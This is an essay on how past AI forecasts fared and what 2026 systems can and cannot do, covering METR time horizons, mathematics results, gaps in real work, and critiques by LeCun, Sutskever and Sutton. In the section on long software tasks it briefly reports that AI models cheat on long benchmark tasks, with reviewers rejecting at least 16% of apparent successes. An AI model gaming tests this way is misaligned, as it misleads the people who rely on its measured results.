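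| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10^16 for a thousand dollars by about 2023 | A gaming card costing a little over a thousand dollars did about 5 × 10^13 |

Moravec's first forecast was wrong by a factor of more than 5,000, counting both speed and price. Within a few years he had switched to a much slower trend, and his 1988 forecast came true early. Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic by a factor of about 400, although the gap is smaller for the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use.

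In 1977 Moravec wrote that if software kept pace with hardware, machines that think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years. Neither the machines nor the hardware he expected appeared by then, so the failed forecast is little evidence about whether software would have kept pace.

Bostrom's example is more informative because his hardware forecasts were right. The fifteen years he guessed neuroscience would need ended in 2012, the year AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, but AlexNet owed little to any new discovery about the brain. In 2008 Bostrom explained that he had meant to outline a case for superhuman AI by 2033, and that he put the probability of that outcome below 50%.

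Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a machine will match human intelligence by 2029, is still open. In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu reviewed predictions by futurists, including Kurzweil. Luu recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. But progress since 2022 has made the 2029 date look much less far-fetched. Kurzweil could turn out to be nearly right about AI despite missing his hardware target by a wide margin. His argument for the date would still have been poor, because he derived it from the growth of computing power.

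In *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, Stuart Armstrong mocked forecasts that rested on "Moore's Law hence AI!" One of his examples is the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that greater than human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, largely because hardware had improved so steadily. Armstrong asked how anyone could say that software "keeps pace" with hardware when no common scale exists for the two. It makes little sense, for example, to ask which computer Excel 2003 corresponds to. He thought that anyone who realises software is important should try to model its progress too.

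Armstrong was right about the argument, and Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023. The hardware trend was still somewhat useful as a rough guide, though people could not have used it to pick the decade. Those who followed it in the 1990s mostly expected human-level AI in the first half of this century, which looks like a better guess than Simon's ten years or Dreyfus's "never".

### Muehlhauser's review and the famous quotations

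The best-known predictions from AI's past may not be typical. For his 2016 review, Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and looked up many predictions in their original sources. He also tried to work out whether he would have believed the optimists or the critics at the time. He described the study as short and his findings as impressions.

He concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now exaggerate how optimistic that period was. Simon famously wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that require handling rough surroundings flexibly, so it isn't clear that he meant human-level AI.

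A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also contained plain errors, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. So a year before Lighthill's report, nearly three-quarters thought it was more than two decades away.

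Some early optimists also underestimated how much computing power they would need, as Moravec complained. Minsky said in 1961 that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone was about three million times as fast as the 704.

After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive soon. Muehlhauser thought the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems. A collection of 65 published forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three were based on extrapolating computing power. Of the 65, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews, so an average of the forecasts would be a poor measure of what most researchers believed.

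Muehlhauser praised Dreyfus but acknowledged that he could never know how the 1965 paper would have struck him if he had not known what happened in the next fifty years. Dreyfus declared in 2007 that he had won, and many of his claims about language still looked reasonable in 2016, when Muehlhauser wrote his review. They look much worse after a few years of language models. Anyone who assesses an old verdict relies on the state of AI at the time of the assessment, so the assessment may change again.

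### Forecasts made with powerful machines

The forecasts that Todd scored in October 2026 avoid some of these problems, because many of the forecasters had given numbers in advance. His article covers 18 months of progress. By then, leading AI companies had computers faster than most estimates of the human brain, so forecasters had less reason to worry that weak machines were hiding what AI could do. Most of them still expected too little:

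| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% solved (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23% solved (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
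| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

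The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

He attributed his mistakes partly to AI having begun to improve faster in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the old one. He also misread small improvements. A rise from 2% to 4% on a test doubles the score, which can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

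Fast hardware therefore did not make cautious forecasts reliable, but the forecasters were not all wrong in the same direction. Most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026, and Todd thought his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of the year might be too high.

The most aggressive forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027* is a scenario published in 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd called the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, because overestimating the pace by a third was a smaller error than most people had made.

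AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd. It lists 12 predictions, five of which had known outcomes by August. Only one of those five had come true, the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

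The difference comes largely from how each list was compiled. The ledger collects the loudest public predictions, whereas Todd drew mainly on people who had answered the same questions as everyone else. Deadlines also matter, because a prediction for something to happen by 2025 is graded years before one for 2035, and people who choose early dates tend to be the boldest. The first results on such a list will therefore usually make AI optimists look worse than the full list eventually does.

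## What today's systems show

In 1976, a defender of AI could fairly say that a program had failed because its computer was a million times too slow. Computers have since passed most estimates of the brain's speed, so that excuse is weaker, and a failure should be stronger evidence for the critics. But AI has improved so fast that many of the failures critics used to cite no longer happen, so they need recent examples of what machines can't do.

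### Long software tasks

METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a system's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the system completes half the time. They timed experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

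chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon measures human working time, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's first estimate, which covered 2019 to 2025.

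The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR's (2026) January task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

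A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours. Cheating also inflates the results for long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

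### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of math problems with answers that programs check automatically. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. In less than two years, that share rose to 94%. Epoch AI has also built a second set, made up of research problems that no one has solved.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who ran the experiment on training text with Han, describes how quickly AI models improved at mathematics. In 2023, he writes, a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Two years later, models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations for fluid flow.

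In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In *167 Years, Then a Week*, Herbst (2026) looked at such problems that AI had answered, or that its developers claimed it had answered, within nineteen months, and found that they had been open for a combined 26,000 years.

The systems still make mistakes. OpenAI released a large batch of results on 6 October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

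Progress has also been uneven within mathematics. Patel grants that AI is better at finding proofs and counterexamples than at inventing theories, and quotes Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both men are right, and the results are awkward for Penrose's view that computers can have no insight, because anyone who shares it now has to hold that none of these proofs required insight.

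### Where people are still ahead

METR's November tests included a few tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

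Ordinary work is also harder for AI than METR's checkable tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from staff learning which tasks to hand over. If *b* is 1 in METR's formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks, nearly twice OpenAI's figure. Some of OpenAI's agents were weaker than the best model METR tested, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

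The results also depend on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days, though doing some tasks of that length is much easier than doing most of them.

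The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between AI models' performance on tests and in real work is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to examine the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For real work, that length was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

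Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks people assign may be impossible. If a tenth of them are, a model has to complete 89% of the others to meet an 80% standard, which halves its measured horizon when *b* is 1. If 19% are impossible, it has to complete nearly 99% of the others, and the horizon falls to a twentieth. Naam's figures are therefore much better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

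A smaller test supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

Reliability is a problem even on METR's tasks. Metavert reports horizons of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 to 4 hours at 80%, and the ratio between the two is not shrinking as models improve. These figures roughly fit the formula with *b* at 1, which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon. For 99% success, the same formula divides the 50% horizon by 99, so 27 hours becomes 16 minutes. METR has not tested the curve that far, but such a large drop would explain why a company might not leave a model unsupervised on a task it usually completes.

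Models are also poor at learning on the job. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, because checkable problems are a small part of the economy. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't do his video editor's job. People also master unfamiliar video games much faster than AI does.

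The clearest recent evidence on robots is a forecast by Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He also expects it to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop. Both would be new, so he evidently thought AI could not yet do either in November 2026.

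### The case that scale was nearly enough

Much of this record fits the view that AI needed a few fairly simple ideas and an enormous amount of computation. Developers trained large neural networks to predict text, then used reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. They had no theory of how people do mathematics. Patel writes that the last decade and a half of deep learning has not needed much new theory.

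He also cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Its central mechanism, *attention*, lets a network draw on any part of a passage, and was already known as a way to train on longer texts in parallel. If Douglas is right, some of the ideas that look essential were easy to find. But that is easier to see in hindsight, and an idea can be essential even if it is easy to find.

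Some of the remaining gaps are in tasks where feedback is scarce. Epoch AI points out that the acceleration it measured was mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a huge scale. No program can check whether a research plan was wise. On this view, the models lack practice rather than some fundamental insight. Faster chips alone would not provide that practice, so this explanation supports Moravec less than it first appears to.

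### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, whose group built the postcode reader of 1989, has argued for years that language models lack something basic. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds *world models*, systems that predict how their actions will change a situation. A machine with a good world model could try out plans internally before acting. LeCun wants the model to predict an abstract description of the future, because most details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, are unpredictable and irrelevant.

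He supports this with a calculation about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes.

Yann LeCun argues that a child takes in about as much visual data as all the text used to train a large language model, yet understands the physical world far better. He concludes that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence. But bytes of video and bytes of text are not equally informative, which weakens the comparison. Neighbouring points in a picture are often nearly the same, whereas writers leave out most of what is obvious.

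His other well-known argument is that a model is more likely to make a fatal mistake the more it writes. If the chance of such a mistake is *e* for each token, the chance of getting through *n* tokens without one is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 0.1%, that is only 37% for 1,000 tokens. Later results have badly weakened this argument. The formula assumes that every mistake is permanent, but reasoning models write many thousands of tokens and still reach correct answers, partly because they go back and correct mistakes.

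LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better, because robots still lag behind. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on only 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan robot arms' movements well enough to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. The result shows that the approach can work, but a rival method might do as well with the same video.

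### Sutskever and the age of research

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, when companies had a recipe and could improve their models by making everything bigger. He thought that period was ending and that AI was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

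Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He described two students who practise competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. The second student will probably have the better career, but developers train models like the first.

He also distinguished the compute needed to find an idea from the compute needed to exploit it. AlexNet's creators used two graphics cards, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips. These examples are good evidence that new ideas don't always have to wait for the largest machines, although many ideas that looked promising at that scale later failed.

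The first part of Sutskever's case has weakened in the year since then. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, so the old recipe had not run out. But if the earlier delay came from methods that didn't work, as gw suggested, restarting the scaling took research. His complaint about generalisation has weakened less. AI's successes in mathematics don't refute it, because models have had something like 10,000 hours of practice in mathematics, and they still learn new games slowly.

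### Sutton against language models

Many people cite Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* in support of large language models, but in September 2025 Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that he thought these models were a dead end. They use a lot of computation, as he recommends, but they also depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of his lesson.

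He objects that a language model learns what a person would say, while an animal learns what will happen. A squirrel that misjudges a jump finds out at once. A model that predicts text has no goal in the outside world and gets no feedback on whether a statement is true. It also doesn't keep learning from events once people start using it.

Reinforcement learning has weakened the part of Sutton's argument about goals and truth. When a model writes a proof and a program checks it, the result does not depend on what a person would have said. Sutton could fairly reply that this progress came from adding the kind of learning he had spent his career on, but developers added it to a language model and did not have to start again. His point about learning during use still stands, since it is close to what Patel finds lacking in an AI video editor.

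### The AAAI survey

Many researchers shared these doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

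Nobody can check that answer yet, because human-level AGI does not exist. The question is also vague about what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old, so some respondents may have counted large-scale reinforcement learning as current and others as new. Someone who says that scaling will not be enough may also expect researchers to find the missing ideas next year.

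The result deserves less weight now than it did at the time. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 predicted when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, and their median prediction was nearly thirty years too late. The two groups answered different questions, but the mistake suggests that researchers were poor judges of how far existing methods would go.

### Forecasts revised in 2026

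Several forecasters changed their predictions during the year, mostly towards earlier dates. In January Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, guessed that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Within two months a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. In November METR found a time horizon of 27 hours, close to her original guess, though it used different and harder tasks.

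The largest revisions followed METR's three-month study inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

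Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), the group behind *AI 2027*, brought their forecast forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

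Patel changed his mind that month too. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is mathematics. AI companies mostly want to know which training methods work, and they can often measure that. Persistent search through known ideas might therefore achieve even more in AI research than in mathematics, where people also want to understand the result.

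A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody has to define the measure first, and that turning vague goals into measures a model can't exploit is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and that methods developed for one task often help with others. METR's test bears on this dispute because designing an evaluation is the kind of work Wu had in mind, and the best model was only on the borderline. When OpenAI's staff discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, but they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

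In his debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about what better AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of computers and data. Kokotajlo thinks they could improve the methods by many factors of ten, but Erdil doubts that the evidence justifies much confidence in this. Erdil's more cautious forecast, unlike Kokotajlo's, relies on a shortage of compute, which Moravec once used to defend AI.

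All these people had seen much the same evidence and still disagreed by more than a decade. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls it a "shell game" when sceptics promise to reconsider once AI does some remarkable thing, then name another as soon as it does. A defender of AI who demands a bigger computer after every failure is making the same mistake.

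### Can a defender still blame the hardware?

Slow hardware is no longer a plausible excuse when it comes to running a model. At its public prices, OpenAI valued a typical researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day. Each day, a researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days on average, so an agent cost roughly $53 an hour. If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $53 would pay for about 21 of them, with a combined peak speed twenty times Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. The public price covers more than chips, so the true number of chips is probably lower. Even with a tenth as many, slow hardware would be a poor explanation for an agent's failure at a three-hour task.

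Limited training compute is a better excuse. The largest training runs still use far less physical compute than Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, so a defender can say that models learn slowly because nobody has trained one for long enough.

A developer could test this with models of several sizes. In an invented example, people need 10 hours to master an unfamiliar video game, while three models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute need 400, 200 and 100 hours. Each tenfold increase in compute halves the time, so matching people should take about 2,100 times as much compute as the largest model had. At the recent growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, that would take about six years. The defender could then name a compute threshold and a date, and critics would know how long to wait. If the three models instead needed 400, 390 and 385 hours, a lack of compute would be a much less convincing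 explanation for the gap. Companies already train models at several sizes and could publish the real numbers.

Defenders of AI have a different excuse for robots, which must react in real time and can carry only so much hardware. McCarthy's slow-run test can check this excuse for jobs that allow long pauses, such as folding a shirt, but not for catching a ball. A shirt on a table stays where it is, so the robot can wait an hour between movements while a data centre works out the next one. If the robot then folds the shirt properly, computing speed was the obstacle. If it still crumples the shirt, a faster onboard computer would not have helped, and defenders have to blame the robot's hands, training or program.
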